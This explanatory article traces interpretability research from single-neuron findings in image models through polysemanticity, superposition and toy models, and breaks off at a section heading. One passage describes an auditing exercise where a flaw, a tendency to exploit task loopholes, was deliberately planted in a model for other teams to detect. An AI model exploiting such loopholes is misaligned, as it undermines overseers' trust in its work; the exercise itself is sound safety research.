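# Why neural network interpretability research slowed after its early successes, and what changed its pace

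## What interpretability research is, and how its pace can be judged

Interpretability research is the effort to work out what computations a trained neural network performs and to describe them in terms a person can follow. Neural networks are the programs behind image recognition and language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose a network's structure and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, it comes without a description of how it works.

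In the years up to about 2021, the field had its first clear successes with single units of image-recognition networks. Progress then slowed, recovered, disappointed a second time and picked up again in 2025 and 2026. Whether progress actually slowed depends on what one measures, which depends on what the researchers are trying to explain.

### From an input to an output

A network is a chain of layers. An image enters as a list of pixel values, and text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which becomes a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new numbers from those of the layer before it.

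In the simplest kind of layer, each new number comes from one neuron. The neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks just replaces negative results with zero. With inputs x₁, x₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant b, the neuron's output is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

This output is the neuron's activation on that input. Researchers also use "activation" for a layer's full list of outputs. Activations change with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article from an early project on image models, compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the weights correspond to the machine instructions.

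Sometimes an activation has a plain meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of one orientation. Such a neuron takes much of its input from cruder curve detectors one layer earlier, and its positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so small pieces of curve in the right places add up to a high activation. This explains both what the neuron responds to and how the weights make it respond.

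Language models use a layout called the transformer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it around the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. The list starts out standing for the token itself. Every later layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of everything that earlier layers have contributed. The layers alternate between two types:

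- An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each available token a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to one. It extracts some information from each token's stream, mixes the extracts in proportion to the shares, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream.
- An MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron") processes each token separately through a wide layer of neurons, usually about four times as many as there are numbers in the residual stream, and adds the result back to that token's stream.

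After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

In a language model, a "neuron" is a hidden unit of an MLP layer. Individual neurons are a reasonable place to look for meaning because the function that cuts off negative values acts on each one separately, which isn't true of other ways of dividing up the layer. The residual stream has no such natural units. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with all the weights that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason for any single number in the stream to mean something alone. The stream is also crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred neurons for each entry in the stream.

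### Features, directions, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "there is a wheel here" or "this text is in French". A single neuron may represent it, or many neurons may represent it together. To cover both cases, researchers describe a feature as a direction in activation space. If a layer has a thousand neurons, its activations on one input are a thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction gives each axis a fixed weight. Suppose a network represented "dog" with a weight of 0.6 on one neuron and 0.8 on another. If an image produced activations of 3 and 4 in those neurons, the strength of "dog" would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and either neuron alone would show only part of it.

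Olah and colleagues proposed, in a claim they labelled speculative, that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) still calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive". It defines features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and it does not require them to match human concepts. Because the term is so loosely defined, researchers run into trouble later when they try to count features.

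A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching a component off, or fixing its output at a constant value, to see what changes. If they ablate the wheel detectors and the car detector responds as before, either the proposed circuit is wrong or another part of the network does the same job.

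This kind of research, which takes a network apart into components and tries to reconstruct the computation from them, is called mechanistic interpretability. It differs from saliency mapping, which produces images that highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that the maps from one widely used method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed, so those maps could not have been explaining anything the network had learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of this test depends on the data and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. This weakens the case against that method, but looking right is still not a good reason to trust a map.

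### Three measures of pace

The volume of research is the easiest thing to measure, by counting papers, researchers, funding and attendance at meetings. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop on the subject at a major machine-learning conference, reports that the second one drew more than 600 people in 2025. Such numbers measure how much effort goes into the research but not what it finds.

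The share of a network that researchers can explain is closer to what most people would mean by progress, but both the amount explained and the total it is divided by are open to argument. Work on GPT-2 XL, an older language model, shows the difficulty of measuring the amount explained. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4, a much newer model, to write short explanations for GPT-2 XL's neurons. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, those explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Nick Cammarata, who had started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to GPT-2 XL in 2026 with newer tools. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main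 meaning.

GPT-2 XL stayed the same between the two measurements, but the tools and the test both changed. "Has one main meaning" is a different criterion from "a short explanation captures half the variation". The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both real progress and the change of test, and we can't work out the share of each from the two figures alone. *I Can See Everything*, an essay on the reception of Cammarata's work, makes the same objection to his figure of roughly 90% for a newer model.

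The denominator can be just as uncertain. In April 2025, for example, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may hold a billion or more. On those numbers, the company had found at most about 3% of the model's features. That percentage is as uncertain as the billion, which is a guess, although the 30 million is a count.

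The third measure is usefulness, meaning whether an explanation lets someone do something they could not otherwise do, or could not do as well, such as predicting a failure, finding a hidden flaw or removing it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately planted a flaw in a model, for example a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams had to find out what was wrong. More than one team succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. This is limited evidence of usefulness, because the teams might have succeeded without the tools, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that nobody planted.

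The three measures can move in opposite directions. The exercise with the planted flaw had some practical value when, by Amodei's estimate, researchers had found only a small fraction of the features. He concedes in the same essay that even a complete list of features and circuits would leave a gap between theory and practical use.

The reverse happened in October 2026. The reported share of readable neurons jumped, yet Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He objects to the share itself because he thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. Hindustan Times reports another worry, which would apply even if the count were right. Understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee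 a complete picture, Nanda argues, since a neuron with an innocent meaning might contribute to something harmful in combination with others. Someone who wants assurance that a model is safe may therefore care most about what remains unexplained, even if it is the smaller part.

Volume can rise while the other two stay flat, because unsolved problems also attract researchers. It can also rise while researchers disagree about which of the other two to pursue. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed their programme around a debate between "ambitious" approaches, which roughly aim to explain as much of the network as possible, and "pragmatic" ones, which aim to explain whatever helps with the task at hand.

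### Testimony that progress stalled

Two people close to the work have written that it got stuck, and both are referring to how much of a network they could explain. Amodei recalls that researchers studying image models between 2014 and 2020 identified neurons for concepts such as cars and wheels. When he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they could again interpret some neurons, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. He attributes this to superposition, in which a network is hypothesized to store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, and writes that the difficulty "blocked progress for a while".

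Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, gives a similar history but draws a different conclusion. He writes that the field began by studying a network's own neurons and circuits, then "fell back" to training a second model to untangle the first, because networks seemed to be "tangled knots". He now believes they mostly were not tangled. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from the same month, adds that by his own account he had left interpretability "pessimistic" about its future.

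Both men write with hindsight, and both have a stake. Amodei's company helped develop the method he credits with ending the blockage, and Cammarata's argument depends on the detour having been largely avoidable. Their shared claim that reading neurons directly made little further progress for some years is therefore more credible than what either says about the causes.

Researchers reported obstacles in their papers at the time. In March 2020, while work on image models was succeeding, Olah and colleagues already called neurons with several unrelated meanings "a major challenge" for their programme. They explained that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of the small language models they studied, partly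 because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", which they described as a major weakness of the work.

The same paper reports real gains in understanding attention heads, so what stalled was the understanding of MLP layers, which contain a language model's neurons. These sources are not independent, however. Cammarata is an author of the 2020 paper and Amodei of the 2021 one, so their agreement shows how a small circle of researchers saw its own progress, which is not quite a measurement of the field's.

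The periods in the table overlap, since researchers were still reporting new successes with neurons when the first doubts appeared in print.

| Period | Phase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| To about 2021 | Neuron successes | Researchers found readable neurons in image models, and circuits that connect some of them. |
| About 2020 to 2023 | First slowdown | Most neurons, above all in language models, seemed to respond to unrelated things. |
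| 2023 to 2024 | Recovery through sparse features | Researchers trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, and could put a label to many of those directions. |
| 2024 to 2025 | Second disappointment | The learned features proved incomplete, and they helped less with practical tasks than researchers had hoped. |
| 2025 to 2026 | Circuit tracing, AI agents and the return to neurons | Researchers followed computations from feature to feature, gave more of the work to AI agents, and reported that many single neurons are readable after all. |

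## Reading single neurons in early networks, 2013 to 2021

Most early work on reading neurons dealt with convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time. A convolutional network applies each small set of weights at every position in an image, producing a map of activations with one number per position. Researchers usually treat the whole map as one neuron (many papers call it a "unit" or a "channel") and summarize it by its average or peak.

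### Finding or making an image that excites a neuron

The simplest way to guess what a neuron detects is to run the network on a large collection of images and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. Researchers call these images the neuron's dataset examples. If they all show dogs, the neuron may detect dogs, but it may instead detect fur or grass, which often appear in photographs of dogs.

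To tell such possibilities apart, researchers can make an image instead of finding one. The method, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains in detail, searches for

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)],

where x is an image, a(x) is the neuron's activation on that image, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The search starts from random noise. At each step a computer works out how a small change in each pixel would affect the quantity in brackets, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. This is gradient ascent. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes. Dogs and grass may go together in photographs, but the search has no reason to add grass unless grass itself raises the activation.

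Without the penalty, the result is mostly noise, with fine, high-contrast patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. This seems to happen partly because many layers skip positions or pool neighboring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the computed pixel changes. R stands for any of several remedies. Some researchers penalize differences between neighboring pixels, which removes noise but also discourages real edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that a pattern has to excite the neuron in slightly different positions. A stronger remedy restricts the search to images that a second network has learned to treat as realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures but makes it hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the second network.

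A single synthetic image can also mislead by being too specific. The image generated for one neuron in InceptionV1 looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, so dog-like fur became the better guess for what the neuron detects. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon with a similar color and texture. It makes sense to use both methods because synthetic images are better at isolating what causes a neuron to activate, while dataset examples show the variety of things it responds to in practice.

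### Are neurons better places to look than random directions?

An early test of the dataset-example method cast doubt on reading single neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether a neuron is any more meaningful than a random mixture of neurons. They found the held-out images that scored highest on one neuron, then those that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer's activation space. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They saw the same kind of resemblance in AlexNet, a larger network trained on photographs. They concluded that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole and that the directions corresponding to individual neurons are not special.

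If any other set of directions could be interpreted as well as neurons, there would be little reason to catalogue neurons in particular. But the researchers compared the images by eye and looked only at the highest-scoring ones. This is weak evidence, because ten handwritten 2s will nearly always have something in common, whichever direction is used to select them.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's impression with a score. They assembled a set of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron they marked its active region, meaning the positions where its activation was among the top 0.5% of all its activations on the dataset. They then measured how well this region overlapped with each labelled concept:

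IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them).

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The researchers counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

That is very lenient for two regions of equal size, which reach 0.04 when they share just under 8% of their area. But the active region is small by construction. If a concept covers 5% of the images' area and a neuron's active region covers 0.5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1 even when every active position lies on the concept. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron is inaccurate or that it responds to only part of what the label covers.

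MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the team worked, lists 99 of the 256 neurons (39%) in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places as above the threshold. Together, those neurons match 61 concepts. Human judges confirmed a written description for 194 of 256 neurons (76%) in the same layer of an AlexNet trained on places. Part of the difference may come from the fixed list of concepts, since a neuron that detects something missing from the list will score badly even if a person can easily tell what it detects. Among the neurons that people could interpret, judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last layer but only 37% in the first.

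The team used the score to repeat the comparison with random directions. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new axis mixed all 256 neurons. Rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. The number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as neurons. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also retrained the upper layers on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without rotation. Ordinary training had aligned many concepts with single neurons, even though the network could work about as well without that alignment.

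This answers most of the 2013 warning. *Feature Visualization* reports from experience that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do, which fits both results.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested neurons that Network Dissection had labeled as object detectors by counting their hits and false alarms. They found that the neurons often missed the object or fired without it. One of the method's own success cases suggests how a neuron can carry real information about an object and still be an unreliable detector of it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report that a single neuron could tell airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else. But only two of the 1,000 classes in that test were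 airplanes. If the neuron erred equally often on both groups and all classes were equally common, its false alarms would outnumber its hits by about 80 to one.

### A neuron for sentiment

Researchers also found readable neurons in text models. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favorable. They found one neuron whose activation tracked whether the text was positive or negative. When they fixed that neuron's value while the network was generating text, it wrote reviews with the matching sentiment.

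The network was recurrent, an older design than the transformer, and it carried a list of activations forward as it processed text. Together, those activations predicted the sentiment of film and product reviews better than earlier methods did. They had no clear advantage on two other tests, one of whether a sentence was subjective and one of what opinion it expressed. The network was trained only on reviews, so the sentiment neuron may have been clear because sentiment matters so much in them. The finding was still encouraging because it was supported by a test of cause as well as correlation.

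### Do readable neurons matter to the network?

A neuron could be easy to describe and still do very little. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. For each neuron they calculated its average activation on each class of images, then a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its favorite class, and μ_rest is its average activation across all other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. The researchers then ablated neurons one at a time, fixing each one's output at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed.

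They compared each neuron's selectivity with the damage done by ablating it in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and a 50-layer network for larger ones (ImageNet). In the digit network, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective neurons did no more damage than ablating the others. These results cast doubt on the practice of picking out neurons because they seemed to stand for one thing.

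Morcos and colleagues note that they did not examine selectivity for features other than classes, which limits the result. A neuron that detects curves will respond to dogs, cups and cars alike, so its class selectivity will be low even though its function is easy to state.

Measuring accuracy across all classes at once can also hide the effect of losing a few specialized neurons. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues removed neurons from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They then tested how well it could tell ski resorts from everything else, a task on which guessing scores 50%. Removing the four most important of 512 neurons in one layer cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Those four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 cut ski-resort accuracy to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

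Redundancy is a further difficulty, because if several neurons do the same job, removing one may change little. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both difficulties by penalizing class selectivity during training instead of altering the finished network. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and in some cases it made them worse. The 2018 warning therefore holds up for neurons picked for responding to a single class, but it has much less bearing on neurons for edges, curves or snow, features that many classes share.

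### From single neurons to a circuit

In 2020 researchers still disagreed about whether neurons detected anything meaningful. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), some researchers had responded to the scepticism by publishing several papers with extremely detailed accounts of a few neurons, hoping to settle the question for at least those.

*Zoom In* set out the program behind this work. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built it on three claims, beginning with the one about features and directions described earlier:

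1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They are often simply single neurons, and researchers can study them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

Their best evidence for the first claim came from curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each of these neurons responds to curves of one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. The researchers synthesized images to excite the neurons and got curves. The photographs that excited the neurons most also contained curves in the expected orientation. Drawings of curves excited them too, but straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers slowly rotated an image, one neuron's activation fell as that of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

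Three further tests used the connections. The weights leading into the neurons looked like a method for finding curves, and the later neurons that used their output detected things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals. In the third test, the researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is the most demanding of the seven tests, because a vague or mistaken explanation would be unlikely to produce working weights. The team still could not explain many of the smaller weights, or rule out that something else occasionally makes the neurons fire.

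The car detector illustrates the second claim. It sits in a later layer and takes input from window, wheel and car-body detectors. For each of these, the network has a small grid of weights, one per position, that determines where the part has to be. Window detectors excite the car detector when they fire at the top of the grid and inhibit it when they fire at the bottom, and wheel detectors do the opposite. Car-body detectors excite it over much of the grid, more strongly toward the bottom.

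The arithmetic is easy to follow with each grid reduced to two positions. The numbers here are invented, but the signs follow the circuit.

| Earlier detector | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | −1 |
| Car body | +1 | +2 |
| Wheels | −1 | +2 |

Suppose every detector outputs 1 where its part is present and 0 elsewhere, and the car neuron's constant is −5. An upright car has windows at the top (+2), a body in both positions (+1 and +2) and wheels at the bottom (+2), so the sum is 7 − 5 = 2 and the neuron fires. If the car is upside down, the body contributes 3 as before, but the wheels and windows contribute −1 each. The sum is 1 − 5 = −4, which the neuron turns into 0. A bicycle has wheels at the bottom but no car body or windows, so the sum is 2 − 5 = −3 and the neuron also outputs 0.

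Read this way, the weights amount to a rule about which parts a car has and how they are arranged. The rule can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing one of its weights. The weights that Olah and colleagues show are slightly simplified. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate step, so the team multiplied together the weights on either side of it, ignoring the cut-off of negative values in between.

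They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim. In several image models with different designs, they had seen curve detectors and neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Nobody had yet systematically compared the circuits behind them.

### Neurons that respond to an idea in several forms

In 2021 Goh and colleagues at OpenAI extended the approach to CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. They reported "multimodal" neurons, which responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. One fired for pictures of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". No shared color or texture could explain that, so the finding was evidence against the view that image networks recognize little more than surface patterns.

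This work also exposed a weakness in CLIP. If a neuron responds to a written name much as it does to the thing itself, text in a picture might fool the model. For example, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) still counts this work among the early studies that found neurons "closely aligned with recognizable concepts".

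### How far the successes reached

These results suggested that researchers could catalogue a whole network. In his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes reverse engineering a network in two steps, neither of them easy. The first is to understand all the neurons correctly, and the second is to understand the weights that connect them. A network has a finite number of neurons, so if nearly all of them had a describable function, enough work would complete the first step and make the second possible. If the third claim also held, much of the catalogue would apply to other models. *Zoom In* raises the possibility of a "periodic table of visual features".

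The evidence for this came from a small and favorable part of one network. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the team's broadest survey covered the first five layers of InceptionV1. Going by the published layer widths, these contain 1,056 of the roughly 5,800 neurons in the network's main layers. They detect things like edges, textures, curves and simple shapes, yet the curve detectors alone were the subject of further articles, including Cammarata, Goh and colleagues' *Curve Circuits* (2021). The team studied selected cases from later layers, such as the car detector and a circuit that recognizes dog heads facing left or right.

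Olah and colleagues wrote that they had only begun to understand a single image model, although thousands of hours studying its neurons had convinced them that most were understandable. Their detailed cases could show that some neurons have clear functions and weights that make sense, but not how common such neurons are, because the researchers had not picked them at random. The same network also contained exceptions, such as a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

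## Why most neurons seemed unreadable: polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Neuroscientists had already found a similar property in brains, which they call mixed selectivity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the machine-learning version back to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to several types of input.

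A neuron can respond to several types of input and still have one meaning. For example, InceptionV1's detectors for dog heads facing left and right both feed a neuron that detects dog heads. A polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated things, but it is hard to establish that they are unrelated because they may have something in common that nobody has noticed. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that researchers can be confident when the features occur independently in the data. Outside artificial datasets, though, nobody has a list of the features to check.

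### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it doesn't detect something cat faces and car fronts share, such as a pair of round, shiny things side by side. The images they synthesized to excite the neuron contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common shape. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues concede that some deep commonality remains possible, but they consider a mixture the simpler explanation.

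A circuit in the same network suggested why such mixtures form. Olah and colleagues expected the layer after the car detector to contain another car detector, but the car feature seemed to be spread over a number of neurons that mainly detected other things, particularly dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else before apparently mixing them back in, so difficulty distinguishing cars from dogs does not seem to explain the mixing.

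They called this superposition and proposed that it lets the network use fewer neurons. The network doesn't need a neuron just for cars, because later layers can still work out whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two rarely appear together. That was their interpretation in 2020, but Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, now believes they misinterpreted the circuit.

### Why a list of neurons is not a list of concepts

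Polysemantic neurons interfere with both steps of reverse engineering a network, labelling the neurons and reading the weights between them. Suppose the cat-and-car neuron has an activation of 3 and connects to a later neuron with a weight of +2. It adds 6 to the later neuron's sum whether the picture shows a cat or a car, so a researcher can't tell from the weight alone whether the later neuron detects cats, cars or both. To find out, the researcher has to look for other inputs to the later neuron that distinguish cats from cars, and those may be polysemantic too.

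A concept can also be missing from the list even though the network represents it. If a layer represents "car" as a slight activation of a dozen dog neurons, the list for that layer will contain a dozen entries for dogs and none for cars. This matters for safety because, as *Toy Models of Superposition* argues, a complete list of features would be a significant step towards showing that a model has no circuit for something like deliberate deception. Unless every feature has its own neuron, researchers don't know how many features to look for.

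### Meanings that changed with the dataset

Even a neuron that looks monosemantic may not be. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through BERT, an early transformer language model, and picked out those that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer. The sentences suggested that the neuron encoded something to do with song titles. They then repeated the search on 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. This time the top sentences had nothing to do with songs and seemed to be about historical events, or perhaps just to begin with a date.

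*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that the neurons it studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The sentences also clustered by dataset in activation space, which helps explain the illusion. The top sentences for a direction depend on which part of the activation space a dataset covers. Similarly, a search for the tallest objects finds office towers in a city and trees in a forest, and neither list shows that the search was for height.

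These "neurons" seem to be single entries in the output vector of BERT's final layer, rather than hidden units of an MLP layer, so the study doesn't show how common the illusion is among MLP neurons. It does show that consistent top examples from one dataset are weak evidence of a single meaning.

### A toy model of superposition

By 2022 superposition was the favored explanation for polysemantic neurons, but Elhage and colleagues admitted in *Softmax Linear Units* that it was popular mainly because it seemed intuitively right. Nobody had clearly shown that a network would store more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which many of the same researchers published three months later, demonstrated this in networks small enough to analyze completely.

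The input is a list x of n numbers, each of which stands for the strength of one feature. A feature is absent (0) with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover the originals:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature. The column Wᵢ is that feature's direction, and h is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single feature, the second line becomes

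x̂ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term in the brackets is the feature's own contribution. The sum after it is the interference from every other active feature. Wᵢ·Wⱼ measures how closely two directions align. It is zero if they are perpendicular, positive if the angle between them is smaller than 90°, and negative if it is larger.

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the loss

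L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a real network, some features improve the predictions more than others, and the importances imitate this.

Without the ReLU, the best solution is to give the m most important features perpendicular directions and drop the rest. Any overlap adds an error, whether the interference is positive or negative. The ReLU changes this. Suppose only one feature is active, with a value of 1. The loss is then the sum, over every feature that might be the active one, of

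Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first part of the loss falls as the network represents the active feature better. The second part measures interference with the other features. Negative interference no longer adds to the loss, because the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative bⱼ lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too. Overlapping directions therefore add little to the loss while only one feature is active at a time, but interference becomes a problem when several are active together.

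### How sparsity decides

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so h is a single number. The network can keep the first feature and drop the second (W = [1, 0]), do the reverse (W = [0, 1]), or keep both with opposite signs (W = [1, −1]). In the last case, h = x₁ − x₂, so a positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second.

The costs are easy to calculate if b is zero. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and give the first feature an importance of 1 and the second a lower importance, I. The square of an active feature's value averages 1/3, so dropping the second feature costs Ip/3. Storing both costs nothing unless both are active, which happens with probability p². Each is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, for a total cost of (1 + I)p²/6. Storing both is better than dropping the second feature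 when

(1 + I)p²/6 < Ip/3, or p < 2I/(1 + I).

If the second feature is a quarter as important as the first, the threshold is p = 0.4. The network should store both features when each is active less than 40% of the time and drop the second when they are active more often. Sparsity favors overlap because the loss from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to p, whereas the loss from overlap shrinks in proportion to p².

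Among these options, the second feature's weight jumps from 0 to −1 at the threshold. The researchers call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. To check this, they trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found similarly sharp boundaries. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the case exactly in a comment published with the paper. He found that some of the transitions are smooth, and that the best network stores a blend of the two features if both are important and often active.

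Networks with five features and two dimensions followed the same pattern. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spread like the corners of a pentagon.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon shows how overlap works and how it fails. Its five features, A to E, have directions of length 1 at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Neighboring directions have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and those two steps apart have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809. If b is −0.309 for every feature, it exactly cancels the interference from one active neighbor.

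When only A is active, at full strength, its readout is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbors B and E get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and C and D get −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, which the ReLU turns into 0. The network correctly identifies A but understates A's strength. Lengthening the directions slightly, to about 1.2, and setting b = −0.447 makes A read as 1 while the rest still read as 0.

The table gives the readouts for the original lengths when one or two features are fully active.

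| Feature | A active | A and B active | A and C active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.691 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.309 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the neighbors A and B are active together, the network recovers both. When A and C are active together, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so the network recovers neither. B lies between them and receives interference from both, so the network outputs 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 for B even though B is inactive. A better readout would not help, because the directions of A and C add up to an arrow of length 0.618 that points exactly along B, which makes the two stored numbers the same as if B alone were active at 0.618.

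How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the five is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that two or more are active is

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%, and half of the possible pairs are neighbors, which cause no trouble. Keeping two features and dropping three would fail about 3% of the time, whenever one of the dropped features was active. If each feature is active half the time, the chance of two or more is 1 − 1/32 − 5/32, or about 81%, and the overlap is no longer a rare nuisance.

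A network can most safely overlap features that never occur together. In further experiments, networks tended to put such features in opposite directions and features that always occurred together at right angles. This fits the 2020 interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron, since few photographs show both a cat and a car.

### Why there is more room in high dimensions

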